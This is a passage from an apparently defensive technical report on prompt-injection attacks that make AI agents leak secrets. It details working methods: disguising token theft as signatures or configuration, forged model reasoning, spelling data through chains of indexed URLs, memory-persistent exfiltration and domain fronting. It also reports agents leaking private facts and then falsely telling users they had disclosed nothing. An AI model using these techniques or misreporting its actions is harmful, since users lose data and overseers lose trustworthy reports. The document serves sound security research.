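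The keyword filter has the opposite problem, because the sample key is unrealistically easy for it to catch. The sample contains the words "secret" and "API key", but a real key is usually a string of random characters. To catch such a key, the filter would have to match a keyword in a name elsewhere in the address, and the adversary chooses that name.

An operator who knows which secrets the session holds can do better by searching outgoing requests for those exact values. This works whether or not a secret looks random. However, the egress proxy needs a copy of the secrets, and a secret that is encoded or split can still escape detection.

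### One small model with the secret in view

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they made the attack easy. They put the secret directly in the model's context, so the agent didn't need to search for a file or read an environment variable. They also kept the system prompt short and spelled out how to call the tool. Yet they call their success rates a lower bound, because they used simple planted text and a determined adversary would do better. These choices affect the rate in opposite directions, so the 88% is neither a lower nor an upper bound for agents in general.

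Silent Egress tested only one small model, and others can behave very differently. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models of the time. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

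Those rates aren't directly comparable with the 88%, since the competitors tried many ideas that didn't work and the harmful actions varied. But the competitors could see the conversation before writing an attack, and revise the attack after seeing how the agent responded. The planted text in the Silent Egress experiment was never adapted to the model or its defences. An adversary who knew about the filters could rename the path, encode the secret or look for a permitted site, so the results probably overstate how well the defences work.

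Lan and colleagues expect that more capable models could be more vulnerable, because they follow instructions and use tools more reliably. In the competition, capability was only weakly related to resistance to attack, which gives that prediction little support.

Operators can get a more relevant figure by repeating the experiment with the agent, prompt and tools they will use, plus a fake secret and a server they control. The test should also record the agent's DNS lookups, which can carry data too and which Lan and colleagues didn't test.

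## How wording changes whether a model gives up a secret

The Silent Egress experiment varied where the planted text appeared, how the agent reached it and how many requests it called for, but not the reason the text gave for sending the secret. In August 2026, Md Habibur Rahman and Jaeho Kim of Gyeongsang National University in South Korea tested the effect of changing that reason in *The Framing Gap*. They worked mainly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It ignored every plain attempt to extract a secret, but gave up the secret in every trial with some of the pages that presented the same leak as a routine technical step.

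### One secret and two versions of each page

The agent's job is to summarise a web page. Its context contains a made-up session token and a rule that it may send the token only to one trusted server, not to any other server or the user. After reading the page, the agent takes a single action, either posting data to an address or finishing with a message. A run counts as a leak if the recorded request would have carried the token to another server, or if the message contains it.

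Each trial pairs a clean page with a poisoned one. The attack counts as successful only if the model leaks the token after reading the poisoned page but not after reading the clean one, so a model that leaks regardless of the page doesn't inflate the score.

The task never requires the token, so a leak is easy to recognise. Leaks are harder to recognise in real sessions where the agent needs to use a secret. The furniture shop's scanner, for example, has to send its password to the shop's login page and nowhere else. Rahman and Kim leave this harder case for later work.

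### Plain and disguised requests

Rahman and Kim began with ten classes of attack, including direct commands, instructions hidden in the page's code, false policy notices, encoded text and urgent messages from a supposed IT department. GPT-4o leaked in none of 200 trials. The smaller GPT-4o mini leaked in 10% of trials, always under the one class of attack that steered the agent's choice of tool. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, leaked in 19.5%.

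They then rewrote the tool-choice attack in seven ways. Five made the token look like a necessary part of an ordinary request, and two made the adversary's server look like the trusted one. The table shows how often each version succeeded in 20 trials.

| How the page presented the leak | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly, as data to send on | 0% | 0% |
| As a login field | 0% | 85% |
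| As a field that the data format requires | 0% | 50% |
| As a signature showing that the text is intact | 100% | 100% |
| As a field for limiting the rate of requests | 10% | 65% |
| As a configuration value | 100% | 0% |
| With a server name resembling the trusted one | 40% | 100% |
| With a subdomain resembling the trusted one | 70% | 100% |

In the signature version, GPT-4o attached the token to its summary as if it were a checksum, a short code used to check whether a text has changed. In the version with the false subdomain, it described the adversary's server in its message as the trusted collector.

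The two models failed on different pages, although the same company made them, so an operator who has tested one can't assume that another will resist the same attacks. Four small open models gave similar results, with one exception. Gemma 2 9B went from 22% on the original attacks to 86% on the rewritten set, while Mistral 7B barely changed, from 26% to 27.5%.

The line between plain and disguised attacks is less clear than these figures suggest. GPT-4o mini leaked in every trial of the tool-choice attack from the original ten, but in no trial of the plain version in the table, which was meant to be the baseline for the same class. The two pages presumably differed in wording. If so, wording can matter as much among plain attacks as between plain and disguised ones.

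### The rule that made little difference

To measure how much the confidentiality rule helped, Rahman and Kim removed it and repeated the tests on GPT-4o. The plain attacks still failed every time. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 38.1% of trials without the rule and 31.9% with it.

They argue that GPT-4o treats the planted sentence in a disguised attack as part of its task and carries it out like any other step, so the attack doesn't have to overcome a refusal. They call this instruction/data confusion, the weakness Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. If the model had been weighing the rule against the request on the page, removing the rule should have produced many more leaks.

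The inference is reasonable, though the rule may have helped somewhat. With 160 trials in each condition, the results are compatible both with no effect and with the rule preventing about 17 leaks in every 100 trials. The number of leaks also varied considerably by chance. Two runs of the same set-up produced 51 and 64 leaks, a bigger difference than the one between having the rule and not having it.

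The experiment also tested only one wording of the rule, and a few words can change whether a model follows it. When Rahman and Kim listed the forbidden behaviours, such as signing, encoding or appending the token, and added that the agent must not do so "in any form", GPT-4o leaked the token in none of 120 trials. Without that phrase, it leaked the token in 39 of 80 trials (48.8%).

The original rule prohibited sending the token to any other server, so read literally, it covered every attack that used another server. GPT-4o failed to apply this general prohibition to a particular act. The broader wording fixed this on the test pages, but Rahman and Kim couldn't check whether it would stop a new disguise, because the new ones they tried failed even against the ordinary rule.

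### Why models mistake the source of text

Ye and colleagues found that models identify who is speaking mainly by style. They distinguish two ways a model could resist a planted command. It could detect that the text came from a web page and treat it as information, whatever it said, which would work even against new wordings. Or it could recognise the command because it resembled attacks in its training data, which is reliable only against familiar wordings.

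Many models write out private reasoning before they answer, and they learn in training to act on its conclusions. Ye and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this by forging that reasoning. They asked agents with access to a file of secrets to summarise a web page. When the page contained only a fake user command to upload the file, most of the models obeyed in 0% to 2% of attempts, and one small model obeyed in 26%. When the page also contained a passage that imitated the model's reasoning and justified the upload, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%.

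The quality of the justification hardly mattered. In a related test with harmful chat requests, absurd arguments, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. But when Ye and colleagues rephrased the forged passages to remove their characteristic style while keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. A model that had identified the passage as coming from outside should have rejected the absurd arguments in either style.

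Simply stating who is speaking can mislead a model. Ye and colleagues placed the same command in 212 different wrappers, 24% of which included a statement that the text came from the user. When they ranked the wrappers by how strongly the model's internal activity represented the command as the user's, all of the top 5% included such a statement.

GPT-4o's behaviour in *The Framing Gap* looks like the second kind of resistance. When Rahman and Kim changed a working attack page to describe the token as a credential, the attack failed every time. Removing the confidentiality rule had changed little. The model seems to have responded to words common in attacks rather than to its operator's instructions.

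However, role confusion may not explain why the disguised requests worked. A model could recognise that a passage came from a web page and still believe it. The agent that logs in to Vervier's fake identity provider may be doing this. Rahman and Kim recorded only the model's actions, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

Ye and colleagues measured internal activity in four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They leave open whether larger models represent roles in the same way.

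### The attacker's odds

The success rate of a disguised attack depends heavily on its exact wording. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of the page that presented the token as a signature and ran each one ten times on GPT-4o. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 points.

They then calculated the chance that at least one of several versions would work. If each version had a 52% chance, the probability that at least one of three would work is 1 − 0.48³, or 89%. The actual figure is 96%, because the versions' success rates were so unequal. The published numbers fit only one set of rates: two versions always worked, one worked 60% of the time, and two never worked.

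There are ten ways to choose three of the five versions. Nine of these include at least one version that always works. The tenth consists of the two that never work and the one that fails 40% of the time. The chance that all three fail is therefore:

P(all three fail) = (1/10) × 0.4 = 0.04

That leaves a 96% chance of success. The same calculation gives 82% for two versions and 100% for four. Most of the advantage comes from changing the wording. An adversary who picked one version at random and used it three times would succeed only about 59% of the time, because repeating a sentence that never works doesn't help.

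The 96% applies only to these five sentences. Rahman and Kim wrote them by hand from one of their two most successful disguises rather than drawing them at random from everything an adversary might write, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that. If one of the two reliable versions had never worked, the result would have been 78%. They also wrote five versions of the page that presented the token as a configuration value. Only one worked, in 70% of its trials, so the chance of success with three of the five is 42%.

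The usual confidence intervals measure how much a rate might change if someone ran the same pages again, but not how much it might change with different pages. Rahman and Kim make this point about their own results, and it applies to any benchmark that uses a fixed set of attacks.

Finding a working disguise was harder than rewording one. Rahman and Kim wrote 13 new disguises, and none worked in a total of 130 trials. They had expected a disguise to work if the token was a natural value for the field, but they dropped that theory when the results contradicted it. Some of the same ideas did work when they inserted them into a page that was already effective. Pages that called the token an arbitrary identifier then succeeded in 10 of 40 trials.

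So once someone publishes an effective page, other people can adapt it with little skill. The 130 failures are only weak evidence that new disguises will fail, because a determined adversary could use software to generate and test thousands of them.

### Defences that read the text and defences that don't

Rahman and Kim compared several defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using the plain baseline and the seven disguised versions.

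| Defence | How it works | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.2% |
| Channel separation | Puts the page in a separate input marked as untrusted | 38.8% |
| SecAlign | Adds training to ignore commands in that input | 32.5% |
| Planner and reader split | Keeps the page away from the model call that chooses actions | 0% |
| Allowlist | Refuses requests to any server except the trusted one | 0% |

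SecAlign, a defence published in 2025, trains a model on pairs of answers, one that performs the user's task and one that obeys an injected command, so that it learns to prefer the first. Rahman and Kim checked their setup with a standard injection that tells the model to print a certain phrase. The undefended model obeyed in all 20 attempts and SecAlign in none. SecAlign therefore works against the kind of attack it was trained on, but this protection didn't extend to disguised requests. Its developers designed it for answering questions about text, not for an agent with tools, so the test was outside its intended use.

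Both of these defences had higher leak rates than no defence. Rahman and Kim attribute the 17.6-point spread to ordinary variation between runs, which they put at about 13 points. But their two identical runs differed by 13 leaks, which is 8 percentage points, and 17.6 is larger than either figure. The separate channel may have made this model more likely to leak, but one run with eight pages isn't enough to show that it did.

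The planner and reader split worked because the model call that read the page never had the token. The agent still produced a good summary in nine of ten runs on clean pages, but with so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Summarising a page is also an easy case because the agent can plan the whole task before reading anything, whereas a scanner has to choose its next step from what it finds.

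The allowlist's 0% follows from its definition. A leak to a server means the token goes somewhere other than the trusted server, and the allowlist blocks every such request. It still protects the token whenever the operator can name all the permitted destinations in advance, but the study can't show how often that is possible.

A filter that searches outgoing requests for the token is less restrictive, because it allows harmless requests to other servers. Rahman and Kim found it easy to evade. When the page told GPT-4o to encode the token first, the attacks succeeded in 50% of trials with the filter and 56.7% without it. They then extended the filter to decode the encodings they had used, which reduced the rate to 0%. But when the token was encoded with a simple letter-substitution cipher that they had deliberately left out of the filter, it got through every time. The content filters in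 the Silent Egress experiment would probably also have done badly against a page that told the model to encode the token.

A different kind of check did detect the disguised requests. Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o mini a page and asked only whether it contained an instruction to disclose, sign, encode or transmit a secret. The model flagged all 80 pages it saw from the plain and disguised set, and no clean pages. As an agent, the same model had leaked the token in 62.5% of trials with those attacks. A model can evidently miss an instruction while working on a task, even if it finds that instruction when told what to look for.

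The detector's prompt closely described this type of attack, so Rahman and Kim treat 100% as an upper limit. False alarms would probably be a bigger problem outside the laboratory, because documentation for online services often includes instructions to attach signatures and tokens to requests, and a penetration-testing agent reads a lot of it.

### ChatGPT's 0 of 48

Rahman and Kim also put some of their pages on the public web, gave ChatGPT a synthetic secret in the conversation, and then asked it to summarise the pages. It revealed the secret in none of 48 valid trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4%. Some of the same pages had succeeded every time against GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

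The product could have resisted because it used a different model, had stricter instructions, or filtered the pages before the model saw them. Rahman and Kim rightly do not choose between these explanations. The tests also measured different kinds of leak. The API agent had a tool for posting data to any server, whereas in ChatGPT the secret counted as leaked only if it appeared in the reply to the user. ChatGPT might still have leaked the secret through a web address, as it did with Yang and colleagues' page.

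### How newer models compare

Models have improved considerably since GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23%, apparently for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also retired two of its older injection tests because recent models score too high on them for the results to be informative.

OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red in these tests, and used the same approach in training to make GPT-6 Astra more resistant. The model may therefore be better prepared for these tests than for an unfamiliar attacker.

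The security company PromptArmor ran an outside test of 22 models, called *FrontierBreach*. It planted attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and based the attacks on methods its researchers had seen in real incidents and products. The attacker's aims included data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems.

| Model | Cases in which the attack succeeded | Margin of error (points) |
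|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.1% | ±6.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.5% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor and OpenAI agree that GPT-6 Astra is much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol. Their failure rates for Astra differ by a factor of 36, but the rates measure different things, since OpenAI averages over single queries and PromptArmor counts whole tasks. PromptArmor also advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks, so it had a reason to select attacks that are hard to resist.

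The choice of model matters a lot. The DeepSeek Flash models that the FBI found most often behind ARTEX belong to a family that failed about half the time, while four of the newest models failed at most 10% of the time.

Rates were much higher in other outside tests from 2026. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) used a language model to generate attacks during the test, in 215 scenarios involving services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Without an added guard, the attacks succeeded between 32% and 81% of the time, depending on which of eight models they targeted. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026) tested eight models in 147 workplace scenarios for Alice, an AI security company, and every model failed in most of them.

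Dingeto and Leeney chose tasks in which the user hadn't made clear what the agent was allowed to do. In these tasks, a planted request can look like a reasonable part of the job, which is also how the disguised pages fooled GPT-4o. A model that is very good at rejecting obvious attacks may have improved less at recognizing such requests. Rahman and Kim recommend repeating their measurements as models change, and running a version of their test on the latest models would be more informative than trying another fixed set of commands.

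The route of an attack also matters. A hostile target's attacks reach the agent through tools and outside content. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only about 0.05% of attacks that came directly through the chat, but more often against attacks that came through tools and outside content.

### What repeated attempts add

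Single-attempt success rates understate the risk from a target that can keep trying. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that only Anthropic's showed how the rate rose with the number of attempts.

In Anthropic's tests, the safety of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, depended heavily on the tools it had and the job it was doing. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. After 200 attempts, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

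These figures also show why multiplying single-attempt rates gives the wrong answer. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. It took 200, which suggests that some situations were easy to exploit and that in others almost every attempt failed. Similarly, two of Rahman and Kim's five sentences always worked and two never did.

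A large competition in 2025 showed the same contrast between single attempts and eventual success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts to get agents running on 22 models to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%. But when the organisers built a benchmark from the collected attacks, the success rate was close to 100% for every agent they tested.

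Models have since become better at resisting these attacks. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack. At GPT-6 Astra's failure rate of 0.21%, an adversary would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of success. The true number could be much higher if nearly all wordings fail, or much lower if the adversary learns from each response.

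Forcing an adversary to make many attempts is useful in itself because each one gives the operator a chance to notice. A harness could run a detector on every page and end the session at the first clear injection, which would leave the adversary only a few tries. This would suit an agent that books travel, since it can use another site, but would work less well for the furniture shop's scanner because an intruder could stop the scan by planting an obvious attack on the forum page. The scanner could instead discard the test account's password when the detector finds an injection and continue with the public pages.

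## OpenAI's check on the web addresses an agent may load

If a detector misses an injection and the model follows it, the harness can still check the resulting request. In January 2026, OpenAI described such a check for ChatGPT. Before ChatGPT loads a web address on its own, software outside the model looks for that address in an index of public pages. OpenAI designed the check to stop leaks that can happen just by loading a page, without a form, message or upload.

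### Data in an address

The Silent Egress agent leaked its secret by loading a web address that contained the secret, which the adversary's server then logged. This works even if no page exists at that address. Programs also load many addresses without anyone clicking, for example to display a picture.

ChatGPT's first problem of this kind was that it could display an image from any server. A planted instruction could make it write an image address containing private data, and the user's browser would send that data to the server when it requested the image. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this to OpenAI in early 2023. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, OpenAI showed little interest in fixing it at the time. Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same flaw, blocked such images in May 2023.

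In December 2023, OpenAI added a partial fix in which ChatGPT checked with a server that each image was safe before displaying it. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this half-baked because the iPhone app didn't have the check and an adversary might still hide data in a subdomain or file name. The security company Tenable (2025) found that the check also allowed images with the bing.com links that Bing's search results use to forward visitors to other sites.

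Link previews brought hostile text into the agent's context in the Silent Egress experiment, and they can also leak data. Willison (2024) pointed out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a deceived chatbot in Slack or Discord could post a web address containing private data, and the chat service would send out that data when it fetched the address for a preview. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw was exposed to this attack in its default Telegram configuration.

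An egress proxy around the agent helps little here, because the agent only sends its user a message and the chat service makes the request to the adversary's server. The simplest fix is to turn off link previews for the agent's messages, which Slack and OpenClaw's Telegram settings both allow.

### ShadowLeak

Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode for long research tasks, can load pages directly from OpenAI's servers. In June 2025, the security company Radware reported that an email could make Deep Research send out personal data. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes the attack.

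The adversary sends the user an email that looks like a routine message about personnel, with instructions for the agent in text too small or too pale to notice. Later, the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails. The agent reads the adversary's email along with a genuine one that contains an employee's name and home address. It then encodes these details, adds them to a web address that the adversary presented as a company lookup service, and loads the resulting address. The user doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

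Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the security software on the user's computer and company network could not detect it. The user would also have seen nothing odd on the screen.

The attack took Radware several attempts. The model refused plain requests for the data, and when it found the address suspicious, it searched for the address online instead of opening it. Radware had more success after describing failed requests as connection trouble, and reached a 100% success rate after presenting the encoding as a security measure. Radware's explanation is that the software carrying out the request received only a harmless-looking string. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces part of what appears to be the same email and gives a success rate of 50%. Radware had several versions of the email, which may explain the difference.

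OpenAI fixed the flaw by early August 2025. The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent* reports that Radware had seen no sign of anyone exploiting it.

After the fix, ChatGPT would open an address only if it was unchanged from the one it had received, so it could no longer add data to one. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the company got around this. The new email supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening them one at a time. Requests can reach a server out of order, so Radware also prepared separate addresses for each position in the text, such as one for an "a" in first place and another for an "a" in second place.

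Radware reported this in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat.

### The public-index check

Under the general rule in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), ChatGPT lets an agent load an address automatically if it finds an exact match for the whole address in an index of public addresses. The index is built by a crawler, a program that explores the web by following links. The crawler works independently of ChatGPT and has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.

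If there is no match, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address and says that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation. The user then decides whether to open the link.

The reasoning is that a web address already public, independently of the conversation, is unlikely to contain the user's private data. The web address in ShadowLeak would have failed this test. The agent created it by adding an encoded name and home address, so the crawler almost certainly hadn't seen it before.

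OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and gives two reasons for not relying on one. The first is that many trusted sites, such as Bing, forward visitors elsewhere. An adversary can sometimes write an address that begins with a trusted name but sends the visitor, and the stolen data, to another server. A check on the site's name would accept this address, but the public-index check would reject it because the full address, including the data, isn't in the index. The second is that people visit far more sites than such a list could hold, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings.

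OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak user-specific data through the address itself. A page in the index can still contain false information or instructions that deceive the model. The agent can also send data out by other routes. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes one that led from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code to the public internet. Rehberger also worries that some OpenAI developers may not know about the check and may build features without it. The worry is reasonable, because the 2023 check was missing from both the iPhone and Mac apps.

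The check suits an agent that reads public web pages, but the furniture shop's scanner couldn't work under it. The account pages behind the shop's login aren't in a public index, and the scanner looks for flaws partly by trying addresses that nobody has published.

### Information in the choice of address

Even if every address is public, the agent's choice among them can reveal information. Rehberger described this attack in 2023 and notes that OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper on the new check. An adversary needs 36 indexed pages to represent the letters and digits, and a blog of moderate size has that many. In the planted text, the adversary assigns a character to each page. The agent can then spell out a secret by loading the matching pages in order, as it did in ZombieAgent, and every address passes the check.

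The amount of data that can leave this way has an upper limit. If the agent makes k loads and chooses each time among N addresses, there are Nᵏ possible sequences. The server's log shows which of them occurred, so it can reveal at most:

log₂(Nᵏ) = k × log₂ N bits

With 64 addresses, each load carries up to 6 bits, so 20 loads carry up to 120 bits, enough for a random 20-character password drawn from 64 possible characters. A nine-digit identity number needs 30 bits, or five loads.

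Rehberger suggests making the attack harder by caching each page for a few minutes or by forbidding the agent to load the same address twice in a session. In both cases the server sees each address at most once, at least while the cached copy lasts. The agent then has 64 choices for the first load, 63 for the second, and 45 for the twentieth:

log₂(64 × 63 × … × 45) ≈ 115 bits

The rule therefore removes only about 5 of the 120 bits. It would stop a crude attack that needs the same page for every "e", but an attacker can get around this by using a separate page for each position, as Radware did.

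Losing the order of the requests would hurt the adversary more. If the server recorded only which 20 of the 64 pages the agent had loaded, the limit would fall to about 54 bits. But an agent that waits for each page before requesting the next will normally preserve the order.

Limiting the number of loads is the most effective restriction. With 64 addresses, doubling the number of loads from 20 to 40 adds 120 bits, while doubling the number of addresses to 128 adds only one bit per load, or 20 bits over 20 loads. The operator also can't control how many pages an adversary publishes. With a limit of three loads, 64 addresses could carry at most 18 bits and 4,096 addresses at most 36. That limit would protect a long password but not the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user has a particular illness.

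A per-site limit is easy to evade because one adversary can own several sites. A limit across all sites is safer but would make Deep Research much less useful, since it may need to read dozens of pages. The limit would also have to cover more than one session if the adversary can get the agent to return later. In ZombieAgent, Radware put instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory so that the leak continued in later conversations.

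*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes software that gives each destination a budget in bits. The software estimates how much hidden data a suspicious message could carry and delays or cancels further messages once the budget runs out. To limit the attack Rehberger describes, such a budget must count the data conveyed by the choice of address as well as by the contents of the message. The budget also refills over time, so an adversary could still collect data slowly.

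Anthropic had a related problem with Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool could load only exact addresses that came from the user, from Claude's search tool, or from a page it had already fetched. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited the last of these sources. Paul built a site with links for each letter and told Claude that it had to follow them to find its user's profile. The links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. In response, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. This prevents the attack but makes the tool less useful for browsing.

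An adversary may be able to extract data without telling the agent how to encode it. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a site that offered agents a choice of references and recorded which one they opened. For example, an agent working on a question about children's immune response to influenza would choose a page on biological mechanisms over one on clinical outcomes. The site would then offer more specific choices.

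When the site offered four references, its operator could identify the agent's actual need from the log in 93.8% of the trials in which the agent responded. Four choices can carry at most 2 bits, and this accuracy corresponds to about 1.6 bits if the errors were evenly spread. With 16 clearly different choices, the limit rises to 4 bits, but accuracy fell to 50%, which corresponds to about 1 bit. The formula therefore overstates what an adversary learns from an agent's natural choices. It is more realistic when planted text tells the model which address to use for each character.

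The full attack used an average of 6.5 rounds of choices on each of 500 questions from the StackExchange forums. It obtained a usable series of choices 94% of the time, and in those cases it recovered the main concepts in the question with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the attack misses concepts or adds wrong ones. Four existing defences reduced the score by at most 0.03, which is unsurprising because the requests contained no private text to detect.

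Liang and colleagues didn't test a public-index check. It would probably have blocked this form of the attack, since the site created new pages during the attack and a crawler wouldn't have seen them. An adversary could publish a fixed set of pages in advance, but would have to guess which subjects to cover.

Their own defence keeps the agent's page loads from depending on the secret. The agent fetches a fixed number of pages, whatever its private context contains, then chooses among the local copies, where the site's owner can't see the choice. This reduced the F1 score from 0.89 to 0.39. The agent downloads pages it doesn't need, but the defence requires no extra model calls.

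### What a user can judge

OpenAI calls its protection against leaks through web addresses Safe Url. In March 2026, OpenAI said it is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The protection covers pages and bookmarks opened in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, as well as searches and page loads in Deep Research. OpenAI says most attacks fail earlier because the model refuses to cooperate, which would leave few cases for the user to decide.

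A confirmation prompt works best when the user can see what data the agent is about to send and knows who should have it. A user who sees an employee's home address next to the name of an unfamiliar site has good reason to refuse. The same data encoded in a web address looks like the random strings in many ordinary web addresses, so a warning that shows only the web address may not help. A warning that shows the data itself is better, if the software can recognise it.

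Neither kind of prompt helps much if the agent spells out a secret by loading indexed pages. Each page passes the check, so no warning about an unverified link appears. Even if one did, the user would see an ordinary blog post and could not tell that it stood for the letter "k". It would be more useful to tell the user that the agent had just loaded 20 pages from the same little-known site.

Users are better placed to judge some choices that agents handle badly. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTell*, tested whether agents revealed private facts through their choices on ordinary sites with no planted instructions. In one task, the agent read that its user belonged to a trade union, and then registered the user for an event, either through the union or without naming any organisation. It chose the union in 90.3% of sessions, even though the user had told it not to share personal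 details with any website. Across all the tasks, agents that held a private fact revealed it in 61.1% of sessions.

A user asked to approve registration through the union would immediately understand what registering that way revealed. The user can't rely on the agent to mention it afterwards. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent falsely said in its final answer that it had disclosed no personal or account information.

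OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking. If a user sees 20 warnings a day and one in 5,000 involves a real theft, they will see harmless warnings for about 250 days on average before a real one, and by then approving them will probably be a habit. Telling the agent to try another site first should reduce the number of warnings. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the warning appears or how often users open the link anyway, so it is hard to say how much protection the warning adds.

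### Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting for people who handle especially sensitive data. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI first offered the setting to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

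Cached browsing prevents an agent from leaking data through its choice of public addresses. The agent can still pick a page for each letter of a password, but the adversary's server receives no requests, so k in the formula is zero.

The user loses some features in return. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing, Deep Research and agent mode don't work, and ChatGPT can't download files or retrieve images from the web. Canvas, a workspace in which ChatGPT can write and run small programs, normally asks the user before a program connects to the network. In Lockdown Mode, the user can't approve the connection, even if a web page persuades them to try. However, a user with a personal account can turn the mode off for a single chat.

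Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode because it relies on fixed rules instead of an AI system that an adversary might deceive. Willison also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined adversary. That inference seems right because OpenAI acknowledges in its own paper that the choice of address can leak data, although OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode.

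Fixed rules can still have gaps. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT could preview a web page inside a restricted frame, but a pop-up window opened from the preview was not subject to the frame's restrictions. The flaw was in the application that displays ChatGPT's answers, which a check on the model's browsing does not cover. OpenAI has since fixed it.

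Lockdown Mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, so developers have to restrict that separately. In workspaces an organisation manages, connected apps such as email and file storage may stay available, and administrators choose which to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let ChatGPT write to any app, even a trusted one, unless they know outsiders can't see the result. Otherwise, an agent that can't load live web pages could still leak a document by saving it to a folder the adversary can open.

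## Claude Cowork's list of permitted domains and the trusted service that received stolen files

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, PromptArmor demonstrated that Cowork could leak files through a trusted service. Cowork ran code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that could reach only a short list of domains. The list included Anthropic's own API, and instructions hidden in a document led Cowork to use that API to upload a user's file to the attacker's account.

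### How a sandbox checks destinations

The agent's code runs in a container or a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. Neither has a direct connection to the internet. When a program inside needs to download something, it sends the egress proxy a request to connect to a host, such as the npm registry, where JavaScript developers publish packages of reusable code. The proxy makes the connection only if the host's name is on the allowlist. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) explains that allowlists contain names because the numeric addresses of outside services change.

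Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can read the host's name but not the page, the account or the data. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox describes this kind of proxy and warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. A proxy can read the traffic only if the operator installs the proxy's own certificate in the sandbox, so that programs accept the proxy in place of the real site. The proxy can then decrypt, check and re-encrypt each request.

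A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can also misidentify its destination. In domain fronting, a program gives the proxy a permitted name, but the encrypted request is for a different site on the same content delivery network. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox that compares the name given to the proxy with the name in the opening message of the encrypted connection, and refuses the connection if they differ. This stops cruder versions of domain fronting, but the proxy still has to decrypt the request to identify the requested site.

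### From a closed report to a repair

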